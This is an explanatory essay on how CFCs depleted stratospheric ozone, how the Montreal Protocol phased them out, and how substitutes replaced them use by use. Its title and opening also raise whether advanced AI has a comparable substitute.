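# CFC Substitutes and the Montreal Protocol, and Whether Advanced AI Has a Comparable Substitute

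## What CFCs did, how they destroyed ozone, and what counts as a substitute

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. For about half a century, manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays, blow foam and clean electronics. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs were drifting up into the stratosphere and destroying the ozone there, which shields life on the ground from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut CFCs under the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that every member of the United Nations has since joined. They later strengthened it to require industrial countries to phase out CFCs by 1996. Under current policies, ozone over most of the world should return to its 1980 level by about 2040, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025).

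People who argue over controls on advanced AI (general-purpose AI systems at or near the limit of current capability) often cite the CFC case because governments worldwide gave up a profitable technology over a danger that scientists had first predicted from theory. The comparison depends on substitutes. Refrigerators kept working without CFCs because other chemicals replaced them, but it is unclear whether anything could replace advanced AI in the same way.

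### Why industry wanted CFCs

The first household refrigerators ran on ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, which are toxic, and leaks killed people. CFCs, introduced around 1928, do not burn or corrode metal and are close to harmless to breathe at ordinary concentrations. The two main ones, CFC-11 and CFC-12, were cheap to make from carbon tetrachloride and hydrogen fluoride. CFC-12 boils at about −30°C, which suits a refrigerator. CFC-11 boils at about 24°C, so it turns to gas as a foam sets. The CFC-11 trapped in the foam's closed bubbles conducts less heat than air, which made the foam a better insulator.

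In 1986, the year before the treaty, the world bought nearly a million tonnes of CFCs, split roughly evenly among four large uses.

| Use | Sales in 1986 (tonnes) | Share | Main compounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blowing foam | 253,000 | 26% | CFC-11, some CFC-12 |
| Aerosol sprays | 242,000 | 25% | CFC-11, CFC-12 |
| Refrigeration and air conditioning | 239,000 | 25% | CFC-12 |
| Solvents | 195,000 | 20% | CFC-113 |
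| Other | 47,000 | 5% | CFC-11, CFC-12 |

These sums add up the entries in five UNFCCC (2002) tables: *CFC-11 Sales by End-Use Category*, *CFC-12 Sales by End-Use Category*, *CFC-113 Sales by End-Use Category*, *CFC-114 Sales by End-Use Category* and *CFC-115 Sales by End-Use Category*. The shares are approximate. The tables for CFC-113, CFC-114 and CFC-115, which sold in smaller amounts, sort sales only by how soon the gas escapes, so the split relies on notes by AFEAS, the chemical producers' research programme that compiled the data, on what each group mainly contained. The tables also miss some output. Hansard (1987) records a British minister putting 1986 production of the four largest compounds at 1.03 million tonnes, while the tables show sales of 964,000 tonnes.

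The "solvents" row includes the ozone-depleting solvents that manufacturers used to clean metal parts in almost all electronic devices, as well as in cars and refrigerating equipment, according to GRID-Arendal's *CFC end uses in the us in 1987*.

Aerosols fell from 58% of CFC-11 and CFC-12 sales in 1976 to 30% in 1986, after several countries and companies had turned against CFC spray cans. Yet total sales of the two compounds were almost the same in both years, at about 750,000 tonnes, because other uses had grown by nearly two thirds.

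### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a molecule of three oxygen atoms, and about 90% of it lies in the stratosphere, roughly 16 to 50 km up. It forms there when strong ultraviolet light from the sun splits ordinary oxygen (O₂) into single atoms, which join other O₂ molecules to form O₃. The resulting layer absorbs all of the most energetic ultraviolet light and most of the middle band, UV-B. The UV-B that gets through causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops, according to the review article *Stratospheric ozone, global warming, and the principle of unintended consequences* (2013).

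The inertness that made CFCs safe in a kitchen also lets them reach the ozone layer. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere reacts with them, and rain does not wash them out, so they accumulate. They are heavier than air, but winds mix them through the lower atmosphere within weeks to months. They move up into the stratosphere much more slowly. A gas with a lifetime of more than a few decades circulates between the lower atmosphere and the stratosphere several times, on average, before it breaks down, according to *How do emissions of halogen source gases lead to stratospheric ozone depletion?*, part of a guide hosted by the US agency NOAA.

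The breakdown needs ultraviolet light of short wavelength, which oxygen and ozone screen out before it reaches the lower air. Once a CFC molecule has risen above much of that screen, the light knocks off a chlorine atom. For CFC-12:

CF₂Cl₂ + ultraviolet light → CF₂Cl + Cl

The free chlorine atom then enters a cycle of two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Net: O + O₃ → 2 O₂

In the first reaction, chlorine takes an oxygen atom from ozone and becomes chlorine monoxide (ClO). In the second, ClO reacts with a single oxygen atom. Together, the reactions produce two molecules of ordinary oxygen and free the chlorine atom to react again. Chlorine is therefore a catalyst, meaning that it speeds up the loss of ozone without being used up. According to NOAA's *What are the chlorine and bromine reactions that destroy stratospheric ozone?*, one chlorine atom can destroy thousands of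 ozone molecules before another gas interrupts it, and many thousands over its whole stay in the stratosphere. The 2013 review gives an upper limit of 100,000. Because each atom can destroy so much ozone, sales of a million tonnes of CFCs a year could affect the ozone layer worldwide.

The interruptions matter for what happens at the poles. Chlorine atoms react with methane to form hydrogen chloride (HCl), and ClO reacts with nitrogen dioxide to form chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂). Chemists call these two "reservoir" gases because they do not attack ozone directly but can release their chlorine later. Rain removes the chlorine for good only after stratospheric air sinks back into the lower atmosphere, which takes several years on average.

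CFCs spread through the whole stratosphere, but ozone thins far more over Antarctica than anywhere else because the stratosphere there is so cold. Thin clouds of nitric acid and water form below −78°C, a temperature reached in some part of the Antarctic stratosphere for about five months of the year and in the Arctic for one to four. Reservoir gases turn back into reactive chlorine on the surface of the cloud particles. The share of available chlorine present as ClO climbs from a small fraction to more than half, according to NOAA's *Why has an “ozone hole” appeared over Antarctica*. A ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, keeps this air from mixing with air from lower latitudes. The largest cloud particles fall, carrying away the nitrogen compounds that would otherwise convert the chlorine back into reservoir gases. The two-reaction cycle runs slowly at the pole because single oxygen atoms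 are scarce there. But with ClO so abundant, another cycle takes over, in which two ClO molecules join, sunlight splits the pair, and both chlorine atoms go on to react with ozone (net: 2 O₃ → 3 O₂). Weak spring sunlight is enough to drive this cycle, and ozone can disappear by 2 to 3% a day when the sun returns after the polar night.

### How scientists established the cause

- 1971: The British scientist James Lovelock measured CFCs in air over the North and South Atlantic. He and his colleagues later reported finding the gases in every sample.
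- 1974: Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland published the theory that CFCs release chlorine in the stratosphere. They estimated, according to the 2013 review, that releasing a million tons a year would eventually cut ozone by 7 to 13%.
- 1978: A US ban on CFCs in aerosol sprays took effect. Congress had written it into law in August 1977, as the economist Eugenie Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, recounts.
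- 1985: Three scientists of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that October ozone over their station at Halley Bay had been falling since the early 1970s, and suggested CFCs as the cause. Satellite data soon showed the loss over a large region around the South Pole.
- 16 September 1987: Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol.
- 1987–88: Research aircraft flew into the polar vortex in August and September 1987 and found high ClO where ozone was low. In March 1988, by Dugoua's account, scientists attributed the hole to CFCs.

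So governments signed the Montreal Protocol several months before scientists had established that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. They acted on a thirteen-year-old theory, laboratory chemistry that supported it, and alarm at the hole itself. Molina and Rowland had not foreseen that the loss would show first over Antarctica, and nobody understood the role of clouds until after 1985. The link between CFCs and the polar loss is now about as firmly established as anything in atmospheric science.

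### Ozone depletion potential

A replacement for a CFC can be an improvement without being harmless, so regulators needed a way to compare chemicals. Ozone depletion potential (ODP) is the amount of ozone a kilogram of a substance destroys relative to a kilogram of CFC-11, which has an ODP of 1. Multiplying the tonnes of each substance by its ODP gives "ODP-tonnes", which allow quantities of different substances to be compared. Scientists revise their ODP estimates from time to time, but the treaty has standard "reporting values" for this calculation, as UNEP OzonAction (2016) stresses.

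Take 1,000 tonnes each of CFC-12, of the hydrochlorofluorocarbon HCFC-22 and of the hydrofluorocarbon HFC-134a, with the values in the annexes of *The Montreal Protocol* (1987):

| Substance | Tonnes | Treaty ODP | ODP-tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| HCFC-22 | 1,000 | 0.055 | 55 |
| HFC-134a | 1,000 | none listed, counts as 0 | 0 |

A hydrochlorofluorocarbon (HCFC) still contains chlorine, but it also contains hydrogen, which makes it reactive enough for most of it to break down in the lower atmosphere, where rain removes the chlorine. HCFCs are 88 to 98% less effective than CFC-11 at depleting ozone, per amount emitted, according to NOAA's *Are there controls on the production of ozone-depleting substances?*. Emitting 18,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 would deplete about as much ozone as emitting 1,000 tonnes of CFC-12. A hydrofluorocarbon (HFC) contains no chlorine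 and so does not deplete ozone.

The figures are less precise than they look. For HCFC-22, the archived US table *Class II Ozone-depleting Substances* lists both the treaty's value of 0.055 and a 2006 scientific estimate of 0.05, which would make the middle row 50. A kilogram of a new refrigerant also may not replace exactly one kilogram of the old one. ODP measures only harm to ozone, so HFC-134a scores zero in the table above even though the annexes list its warming effect as 1,430 times that of carbon dioxide over a century. That is a large improvement on CFC-12, which is listed at 10,900, but it is still a lot of warming.

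### Three senses of "available"

People disagree about whether a substitute for CFCs existed in 1987. Much of the disagreement comes from the word "available", which can describe a replacement at very different stages. The terms below distinguish those stages.

An identified substitute is known on paper or in the laboratory. A molecule built like a CFC was likely to evaporate and condense like one, so the best candidates were close relatives of CFCs. Dugoua notes that chemists had known them on paper for decades. But chemists still had to learn more about how toxic the candidates were, how they behaved under heat and pressure, and what they would do in the environment. HFC-134a, which eventually replaced CFC-12 in household refrigerators and car air conditioners, was at this stage when the treaty talks began.

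A developed substitute has passed its tests, can be made at scale and works in real equipment. HCFC-22 qualified early, mostly for air conditioning. World sales were already 165,000 tonnes in 1986, according to UNFCCC's *HCFC-22 Sales by End-Use Category* (2002). But US regulators approved it for fast-food packaging foam only in 1988, and it works at a higher pressure than CFC-12, so it could not simply be put into existing refrigerators. Because a chemical can be a developed substitute in one use and merely an identified one in another, a single yes or no on whether all CFCs had a substitute makes little sense.

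A competitive substitute is a developed one that users would buy without any rule forcing them to. The pump spray comes closest. Dugoua describes it as a cheap replacement for the aerosol can, and treats the early national bans and corporate withdrawals as costless and requiring no significant research. But aerosols still accounted for a quarter of all CFCs sold worldwide in 1986, even though pump sprays were on the market, which suggests that people may keep buying a familiar product when a substitute is cheap and good enough. Where buyers did switch, a ban or worry about the ozone layer had often pushed them.

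Substitutes also differ in how they fit into what users already have. A drop-in substitute works in existing equipment with little or no change. A not-in-kind substitute, such as the pump spray, does the same job by a different process or product, without a similar chemical. Either kind may be at any of the three stages.

These distinctions make the two familiar accounts of the Montreal Protocol look less opposed. Dugoua quotes a 2002 *New York Times* article that credited the treaty's success to "readily available" substitutes. She contrasts it with the view of Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, that the protocol moved industry in directions it had thought impossible two years earlier. The newspaper's claim fits spray cans well, while Benedick's fits refrigeration. In 1987 a refrigeration manufacturer could look up the formula of HFC-134a but could not yet buy a compressor and lubricant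 proven to work with it.

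## How CFCs were replaced, use by use

In 1987, HFC-134a was the leading candidate to replace CFC-12 as a refrigerant because very few other molecules came close to meeting all the conflicting requirements. A refrigerant has to boil at the right temperature, last for years inside a compressor and be harmless if it leaks into a kitchen. After 1974, it also had to break down before reaching the stratosphere. Makers of deodorants and circuit boards had an easier time because they could do without CFC-like chemicals.

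### Why so few molecules qualify

CFC-12 has one carbon atom bonded to two chlorine and two fluorine atoms. To protect ozone, chemists had to replace the chlorine, and the practical choices were hydrogen and fluorine.

Hydrogen shortens a gas's life in the air because hydroxyl radicals (OH), reactive fragments of water in the lower atmosphere, start breaking down a molecule by pulling off its hydrogen atoms. But hydrogen also makes a gas easier to burn. Fluorine bonds tightly to carbon, which stops a gas from burning but also helps it persist. Chlorine raises the boiling point, and heavily chlorinated compounds tend to be more toxic. In 1987 Mark McLinden and David Didion, of the US government laboratory now called the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), drew these trade-offs as a diagram. The *Engineered Systems* magazine article "Options and Outlook for Chiller Refrigerants"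 reprints it.

The number in each compound's name encodes its formula. Shedlick, Link and Scott (1998) explain in *Economic Assessment of the NIST Alternative Refrigerants Research Program* that adding 90 to the number gives a sum whose digits are the counts of carbon, hydrogen and fluorine atoms, in that order. Chlorine fills any remaining bonds. For HCFC-22, 22 + 90 = 112, so the molecule has one carbon, one hydrogen and two fluorines, and chlorine takes the last bond. For HFC-134a, 134 + 90 = 224, so the molecule has two carbons, two hydrogens and four fluorines, with no bonds left for chlorine. The "a" marks one of two ways to arrange those atoms.

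| Compound | Formula | Boiling point | Rough lifetime in air | Burns? | Treaty ODP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | CF₂Cl₂ | −30°C | 100 years | No | 1.0 |
| HCFC-22 | CHF₂Cl | −41°C | 12 years | No | 0.055 |
| HFC-32 | CH₂F₂ | −52°C | 5 years | Mildly | 0 |
| HFC-134a | CF₃CH₂F | −26°C | 14 years | No | 0 |

Replacing one of CFC-12's chlorine atoms with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, which also does not burn and has an atmospheric lifetime almost 90% shorter. But HCFC-22 boils at a temperature 11°C lower, so it exerts more pressure when warm. At 40°C its pressure is about 15 atmospheres, compared with about 10 for CFC-12, so it could not directly replace CFC-12 in existing refrigerators.

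Swapping the second chlorine for hydrogen as well gives HFC-32, which does no harm to ozone. But its pressure at 40°C is nearly 25 atmospheres, and it can catch fire. Bivens and Minor's *Fluoroethers and Other Next-Generation Fluids* gives a rule of thumb that fluorine should make up at least 67 to 70% of a molecule's fluorine and hydrogen atoms to avoid flammability. HFC-32 has two of each, or 50%.

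Replacing both chlorine atoms in CFC-12 with fluorine would avoid the fire risk but create worse problems, because the resulting CF₄ boils at −128°C and lasts for tens of thousands of years in the atmosphere.

Adding a second carbon atom solved the problem, because a larger molecule boils at a higher temperature and has room for enough fluorine to prevent burning. HFC-134a has four fluorine atoms and two hydrogens, so fluorine makes up 67% of the atoms attached to its carbons, which is at the very edge of the nonflammable range. It boils 4°C above CFC-12 and has almost the same vapor pressure at 40°C.

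Toxicity is harder to predict from a formula. Du Pont tested a promising replacement for its electronics solvent on animals. Joseph Steed, the company's environmental manager, told the Los Angeles Times in 1988 that the compound had proved highly toxic before the two-year test was over (*Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*). Two molecules with the same atoms in a different order can also differ in toxicity, as Bivens and Minor found when they compared versions of one fluorinated ether.

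Chemists also looked for better substitutes outside this family. In *Search for Alternative Refrigerants* (1988), McLinden and Didion argued from thermodynamics and a database search that halogenated hydrocarbons, the class that includes CFCs, were still the best place to look. From 1990 a Japanese government programme considered about 500 other fluorinated compounds, made 70 and kept three for further study. Bivens and Minor reviewed this and other work and concluded that no ether, alcohol, amine, silicon or sulphur compound yet rivalled HFCs. Both worked for DuPont, which sold HFCs, but later public research points to the same conclusion. STLE's *The search for low-global-warming refrigerants* describes how NIST researchers cut 60 million chemical structures to about 184,000 by size, elements and thermodynamic properties. Further screening left 27, and the most promising were at least slightly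 flammable, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Replacing HFCs as a coolant is the goal of a global accord*. By then the criteria included a low warming effect, a test HFC-134a would have failed.

The table shows what took over in each use in industrial countries. Almost nothing in it was a true drop-in.

| Use | Old chemical | Main replacements | Main period of change | Fit with existing equipment |
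|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerosol sprays | CFC-11, CFC-12 | Hydrocarbons, pumps, sticks, roll-ons | 1975–78 in the US, late 1980s in much of Europe | New filling lines, or not-in-kind |
| Refrigerators, car air conditioners | CFC-12 | HFC-134a | 1990 to mid-1990s | Redesigned equipment |
| Foam packaging | CFC-12 | HCFC-22, then hydrocarbons | Late 1980s | Near drop-in at first |
| Insulating foam | CFC-11 | HCFC-141b, hydrocarbons | Early to mid-1990s | New recipes and some new plant |
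| Electronics solvents | CFC-113 | Water-based cleaning, no-clean soldering | 1988 to mid-1990s | Not-in-kind |
| Asthma inhalers | CFC-11, CFC-12, CFC-114 | HFC-134a, HFC-227ea, dry powders | Mid-1990s to about 2010 | Reformulated drugs and valves |
| Fire extinguishers | Halons | Sprinklers, other agents, recycled halon | Halon production ended in 1994 | Mostly not-in-kind |

### Aerosols

Spray can makers could replace CFCs without a new chemical. In 1975 the American company SC Johnson announced that it would stop using CFC propellants, and it switched to hydrocarbons such as butane and propane. Gillette and other competitors introduced sticks, roll-ons and pumps. Almost every American company had stopped using CFC propellants before the federal ban of 1978, according to Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018) in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes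 for ozone-depleting substances*. The change took about three years. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, estimate that the loss of these customers put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk.

The new propellants were also so much cheaper that Mexico's aerosol industry switched on its own initiative, with government support. Their main disadvantage was the risk of fire, so filling plants needed ventilation and protection from sparks, which CFCs had never required. The new spray cans were much the same as the old ones apart from the gas. Customers who bought roll-ons instead were switching to a not-in-kind product.

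European aerosol companies kept using CFCs and denied that alternatives were available. But Andersen and colleagues point out that European aerosols sold in the United States had been free of CFCs since the American ban, so a lack of technology does not explain why CFC use continued in Europe.

### Refrigerators and car air conditioners

Cooling was different, because the replacement, HFC-134a, existed only in laboratory quantities when governments signed the treaty, and nobody had begun long-term exposure tests on it. In 1988 a panel of chemical experts convened by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that companies would need five to ten years to bring new compounds to market. But DuPont and the British company ICI opened the first commercial plants in 1990, according to Seidel, Ye and Andersen (2015), in *Technological Change in the Production Sector Under the Montreal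 Protocol*. World output reached 50,000 tonnes within four years and doubled in the next three. Before HFC-134a had regulatory approval, car makers jointly announced that they would adopt it as soon as they could get it. Andersen and colleagues think this gave chemical companies the confidence to invest early.

HFC-134a works at similar temperatures and pressures to CFC-12, and McLinden, in NIST's *Refrigerants to the Rescue*, calls it "a good one-for-one replacement." But a mechanic could not simply refill an old system with it, partly because of the oil. Some of a compressor's lubricant always circulates with the refrigerant. The mineral oil in older machines dissolves in CFC-12, which carries it back to the compressor. HFC-134a barely mixes with mineral oil, so the oil collects in the cold coils and the compressor can run dry. Manufacturers switched to synthetic oils, using polyol esters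 in refrigerators and polyalkylene glycols in cars.

Those oils absorb water from the air, and water inside a cooling circuit freezes in narrow passages and corrodes metal. Factories therefore had to keep parts drier and fit different drying cartridges. Car makers changed the rubber in seals and lined hoses with plastic, because HFC-134a seeps through ordinary rubber hose faster than CFC-12 does. Compressors also changed. HFC-134a moves less heat with each stroke at freezer temperatures, so a refrigerator needs a slightly larger compressor. HFC-134a also lacks the chlorine that had helped CFC-12 protect moving metal surfaces from wear.

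Arnold Braswell, president of the American air-conditioning manufacturers' institute, told Congress in 1989 that redesigning and field-testing a product normally took 5 to 10 years, even after a refrigerant was available. The industry finished at the fast end of that range. NIST dates the near-complete switch of new refrigerators and car air conditioners to the mid-1990s, though this describes the United States better than Europe, where refrigerator makers began moving to isobutane, a hydrocarbon, in 1993.

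Forecasts of HFC-134a's price proved too high. CFCs sold for about $1.50 a kilogram in the 1980s. DuPont and the EPA expected HFC-134a to cost 3 to 5 times as much, and ICI expected 6 to 8 times. Seidel and colleagues put its price in 2015 at $7, a little more than double the CFC price after inflation. The 2015 price understates what HFC-134a cost in its early years, because by 2015 developing countries, especially China, made about half the world's supply. Even a high price would have mattered little to someone buying a refrigerator, because the refrigerant was a small part of the machine's cost.

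Some of the reduction in CFC use came from wasting less. CFC-12 was so cheap that mechanics vented what was left in a car's air conditioner before refilling it. In 1988 the EPA, car makers, environmental groups and a trade association of repair shops began a project to develop machines that could recover and clean the gas. Car companies agreed to accept recycled refrigerant under new-car warranties and ordered the machines in bulk for their dealers. Within a year, sales of the machines passed $2 billion, according to Andersen and colleagues. Recycling worked with existing air conditioners and didn't require a new refrigerant, so it could start years before HFC-134a was ready.

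Most home air conditioners already used HCFC-22, which the treaty did not at first restrict. When the treaty later limited HCFCs, no single compound could replace it. Its replacement was R-410A, a mixture of equal parts HFC-32 and HFC-125 by weight. HFC-125 contains enough fluorine to keep the mixture from burning. R-410A runs at a much higher pressure than HCFC-22, so it also required new equipment.

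### Foams

Foam packaging changed quickly because its customers were vulnerable to public pressure. After the discovery of the ozone hole, campaigners targeted McDonald's and other fast-food chains over foam boxes, which many people already disliked as litter. Packaging makers signed an agreement with environmental groups and the EPA to stop using CFCs within a year. HCFC-22 could replace CFC-12 in this use with modest changes, and the EPA quickly obtained the food regulator's approval. Hydrocarbon-blown foam was to follow as soon as factories could handle and ship it safely.

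Insulating foam was harder, since the gas had to stay in the bubbles and slow the flow of heat for the life of the product. The main candidate to replace CFC-11 was HCFC-141b, which boils at 32°C, not far above CFC-11. In 1987 it had not passed full testing and no one produced it commercially. The Los Angeles Times reported that refrigerator makers were also worried because Congress had just required more efficient appliances, and the makers had planned to comply by using better CFC-blown insulation.

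HCFC-141b went into use in the early 1990s. Producers lost a little insulating performance by using it, and its treaty ODP of 0.11, twice that of HCFC-22, meant it could only be a transitional substitute. European refrigerator makers turned instead to pentanes, hydrocarbons that do not damage ozone. Because pentanes are flammable, the manufacturers had to pay for fire protection in their factories.

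### Electronics solvents

Soldering a circuit board requires flux, a chemical that strips oxide from the metal so that the solder will stick. Flux leaves a residue that can corrode the board, and manufacturers used to wash it off with CFC-113. They did better by changing how they washed the boards, or by not washing them at all, than by looking for a similar solvent.

In January 1988 the telephone company AT&T announced a water-based cleaning process that it said worked as well as CFC-113. Other companies chose no-clean soldering, in which the flux leaves so little harmful residue that the circuit board doesn't need washing. Andersen and colleagues trace part of the idea to engineers at Ford in São Paulo, who had made a less corrosive flux from local plants. AT&T and the Canadian company Nortel set up a cooperative with the EPA to develop and share such methods. Its members sold competing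 equipment but hardly competed over how they cleaned it.

Some US military specifications required ozone-depleting solvents, so the armed forces had to abandon them before their suppliers could change. The electronics companies then told their own suppliers that they would accept only parts certified as made without ozone-depleting substances, and offered to finance the change and pay more for parts if necessary. In Thailand, the companies found that 80 or 90% of solvent use went into exports made by multinational firms, including their own, and the firms pledged to stop using the solvents there within a year of stopping at home. The work took most of the period from 1988 to the 1996 phase-out date. A factory that adopted no-clean soldering paid for new flux and process trials but no longer had to buy solvent or run a cleaning line.

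Much of this history comes from Stephen Andersen, who worked for the EPA, co-chaired the treaty's panel on solvents and helped organise many of the partnerships he describes. His account is detailed and probably right about who did what. It is less useful for judging how much the voluntary schemes mattered compared with taxes, bans and the treaty's deadlines, which put pressure on the same companies at the same time.

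### Inhalers and fire extinguishers

An asthma inhaler sprays its propellant into the patient's lungs, so a new propellant needs the same safety evidence as a medicine. Manufacturers settled on HFC-134a and HFC-227ea, which the drug industry calls HFA 134a and HFA 227ea. Zephex's *Toxicology Data for HFA 134a and HFA 227ea* (2020) calls HFA 134a "the most tested chemical ever used", but Zephex is a producer and the claim would be hard to check. One concern was that the new propellants might affect the heart, because people who deliberately inhaled CFC sprays had died of abnormal heart rhythms. The National Academies summarise a 1979 experiment in which dogs breathed HFC-134a and received adrenaline. None developed a life-threatening rhythm at 50,000 parts per million, 2 of 10 did at 75,000, and 2 of 4 did at 100,000. CFC-12 has the same effect at about 75,000 parts per million.

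The new inhaler propellants did not dissolve or suspend the old drug mixtures properly, so companies reformulated the medicines and redesigned the valves. Each new product then needed its own approval. Under treaty exemptions, CFC inhalers stayed on sale in the United States until the end of 2008 for the most common asthma drug and longer for some others. American patients paid more because patented inhalers replaced cheap generics. Dry-powder inhalers, which need no propellant, were a not-in-kind substitute for people who can breathe in hard enough.

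Halons are bromine-containing relatives of CFCs, and the treaty assigns ODPs of 3 and 10 to the two most common ones. They put out fires without damaging equipment or, at the usual concentrations, suffocating anyone, and early tests found no other agent as effective. *Industrial research on alternative fluorocarbons* (Trochimowicz, 1993) describes tests of several of the new refrigerant compounds for this purpose. Most of the early reduction came from no longer releasing halon to test systems and train firefighters. These uses accounted for 90% of halon emissions, according to Andersen and colleagues, and could stop without any loss of protection. Electronics experts also showed that sprinklers could safely protect most computer rooms if the owner kept copies of the data elsewhere. Governments ended halon production in industrial countries in 1994, two years before they ended CFC production,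 and recycled halon has since supplied uses such as aircraft.

### Shared testing and shared data

HFC-134a and the new HCFCs all needed years of animal tests. The companies competing to sell these molecules chose to share the safety work and compete over manufacturing. According to *Industry's cooperative effort to test the health and safety*, the Programme for Alternative Fluorocarbon Toxicity Testing (PAFT) began within months of the treaty, and all 17 major producers eventually sponsored it. PAFT started with HFC-134a and HCFC-123, a replacement for CFC-11 in the cooling plants of large buildings, and later tested six others.

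The testing went in stages so that a dangerous compound would fail early and at low cost. Single exposures, tests for genetic damage and a two-week rat study came first. Four-week and 13-week exposures followed, with studies of birth defects, and the last stage was a cancer study over most of a rat's life. Each company's process left different trace impurities in the product, and a list of them might have revealed the process to rivals. So the companies sent their lists to an independent accounting firm, which merged them before the toxicologists saw them.

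The Scientist's *Industry Briefs* reported that eight producers together paid $2 million to $3 million to test HCFC-141b and expected results in five years instead of six or seven. They worked on production methods at the same time, knowing that a bad result could waste that money. Duminil (1997), in *Biological testing of new fluorinated refrigerants*, puts the tests as a whole at seven years and finds the results reassuring.

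The Alternative Fluorocarbons Environmental Acceptability Study (AFEAS), whose sales figures appear earlier, reviewed how long each substitute would last in the atmosphere, what it would break down into, and how much it would affect ozone and warming. Fifteen CFC producers paid for the study and 52 scientists took part. Mario Molina, co-author of the 1974 theory, wrote the review of how the compounds absorb ultraviolet light. The scientists met in Boulder, Colorado, in May 1989 to agree on conclusions, and their papers appeared in the World Meteorological Organization's *Scientific Assessment of Stratospheric Ozone* (1989). The industry funding is a reason for caution, but outside referees examined the reviews, which reported openly that HCFCs deplete ozone and that HFCs warm the climate.

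Engineers also lacked good data on the candidate replacements in the late 1980s. To design a compressor, they had to know a fluid's pressure, density and heat capacity across its working range. *Thermophysical Property Need for the Environmentally-Acceptable Halocarbon Refrigerants* (McLinden and Didion, 1988) reported that some candidates existed only as custom-made samples and that almost nothing was known about them. *Physical properties of alternatives to the fully halogenated chlorofluorocarbons*, which McLinden compiled for AFEAS, drew on sources ranging from careful published measurements to anonymous data sheets.

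NIST measured the fluids and built the results into REFPROP, a computer program first released in January 1990. The program calculates the properties of pure refrigerants and mixtures using an equation of state, which relates a fluid's pressure, density and temperature. This made blends such as R-410A practical to design. It also gave chemical companies and equipment makers the same figures. Before that, equipment makers had relied on each supplier's own data.

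Research at NIST on the new refrigerants cost only $6.6 million from 1987 to 1996, and NIST paid less than half of that. Shedlick and colleagues asked eleven companies how much extra research they would have needed without NIST's work, and calculated benefits of $3.90 for each dollar spent. The figure is uncertain because it relies on managers' memories and NIST commissioned the study. It also leaves out any electricity that better-designed equipment saved, which could well be the larger benefit.

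### How much the new fluorocarbons contributed

Andersen and colleagues estimate that only 15% of the applications that once used ozone-depleting substances switched to HFCs and similar fluorinated chemicals. Not-in-kind methods, containment (less leakage and more recycling) and doing without accounted for the other 85%. Seidel and colleagues make the weaker claim of "up to 85 percent". The two estimates are not independent, since Andersen is an author of both.

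The 1986 sales data allow a rough check of the 85% figure. Aerosols and solvents made up about 45% of CFC sales that year, and hydrocarbons, pumps, water and changes in soldering replaced nearly all of that. To reach 85%, most of the demand from foam and refrigeration would also have had to disappear without new fluorocarbons. Hydrocarbon-blown foam and recycled refrigerant could account for a good part of it. But output of HFC-134a alone had reached about 100,000 tonnes by the late 1990s, roughly a tenth of 1986 CFC sales, and other HFCs and any growth in HCFCs would add to that.

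The 85% also covers halons and solvents other than CFCs, and a share of "applications" may differ from a share of tonnes. Some in industry had expected fluorocarbons to take about 40% of the old demand. For CFCs alone, the fluorocarbon share was probably between 15% and 40%. It would have been near zero for spray cans and most of the total for car air conditioners.

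## Why producers dropped and then resumed work on substitutes

DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, identified HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer*. It opened its first commercial plant in 1990, but spent nothing on substitutes for several of the years in between. DuPont held half of the American CFC market and about a quarter of the world's, so its decisions strongly influenced other producers and governments.

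### The pledge and the campaign

In June 1975 DuPont promised in a *New York Times* advertisement that, "should reputable evidence show that some fluorocarbons cause a health hazard" by depleting ozone, it would stop making the compounds responsible. Company officials made a similar promise to Congress. The wording left DuPont to decide which evidence was reputable.

DuPont's leaders did not expect to be convinced. Greenpeace's hostile case study *Du Pont* quotes the chairman calling the ozone theory "a science fiction tale" in a trade magazine two weeks later. Maxwell and Briscoe describe a more conciliatory chairman in Irving Shapiro, a lawyer who took the post in 1974 and thought the chemical industry hurt itself by fighting every environmental law. But under Shapiro, DuPont could cooperate on general laws, such as the one requiring companies to test new chemicals, and still resist rules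 on its own products.

DuPont and other CFC producers put $3 million to $5 million into academic research on ozone and argued that regulators could safely wait two or three years for the results. A spokesman said that industries connected to CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed more than 200,000 people. Customers and state legislatures acted without waiting for the results, and the federal aerosol ban followed in 1978. The market changed too fast for DuPont to bring out a less damaging propellant.

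American CFC consumption halved, according to Smith (1998), who takes her figures for this period from a Harvard Business School case. DuPont lost a third of its CFC business. ICI and other European producers kept selling to aerosol makers because their governments refused to copy the American ban. By the end of the 1970s, DuPont was convinced that any further limits should apply to its foreign rivals too.

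In 1980 the EPA proposed to extend its rules to other uses and eventually ban CFCs. The National Academy of Sciences had just predicted that CFCs would destroy 16% of the ozone layer. DuPont helped to set up the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of CFC producers and their customers. The threat of regulation soon faded because the Academy cut its forecast to between 2 and 4% in 1982 and 1983, and the Reagan administration did not want new rules.

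### Why the research stopped

Accounts differ on how much DuPont had spent on substitutes by then. Smith gives $3 million to $4 million a year, or at most $20 million over five years. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, gives about $70 million for the second half of the 1970s. The larger figure may include work that the Harvard case left out, but neither account explains the difference.

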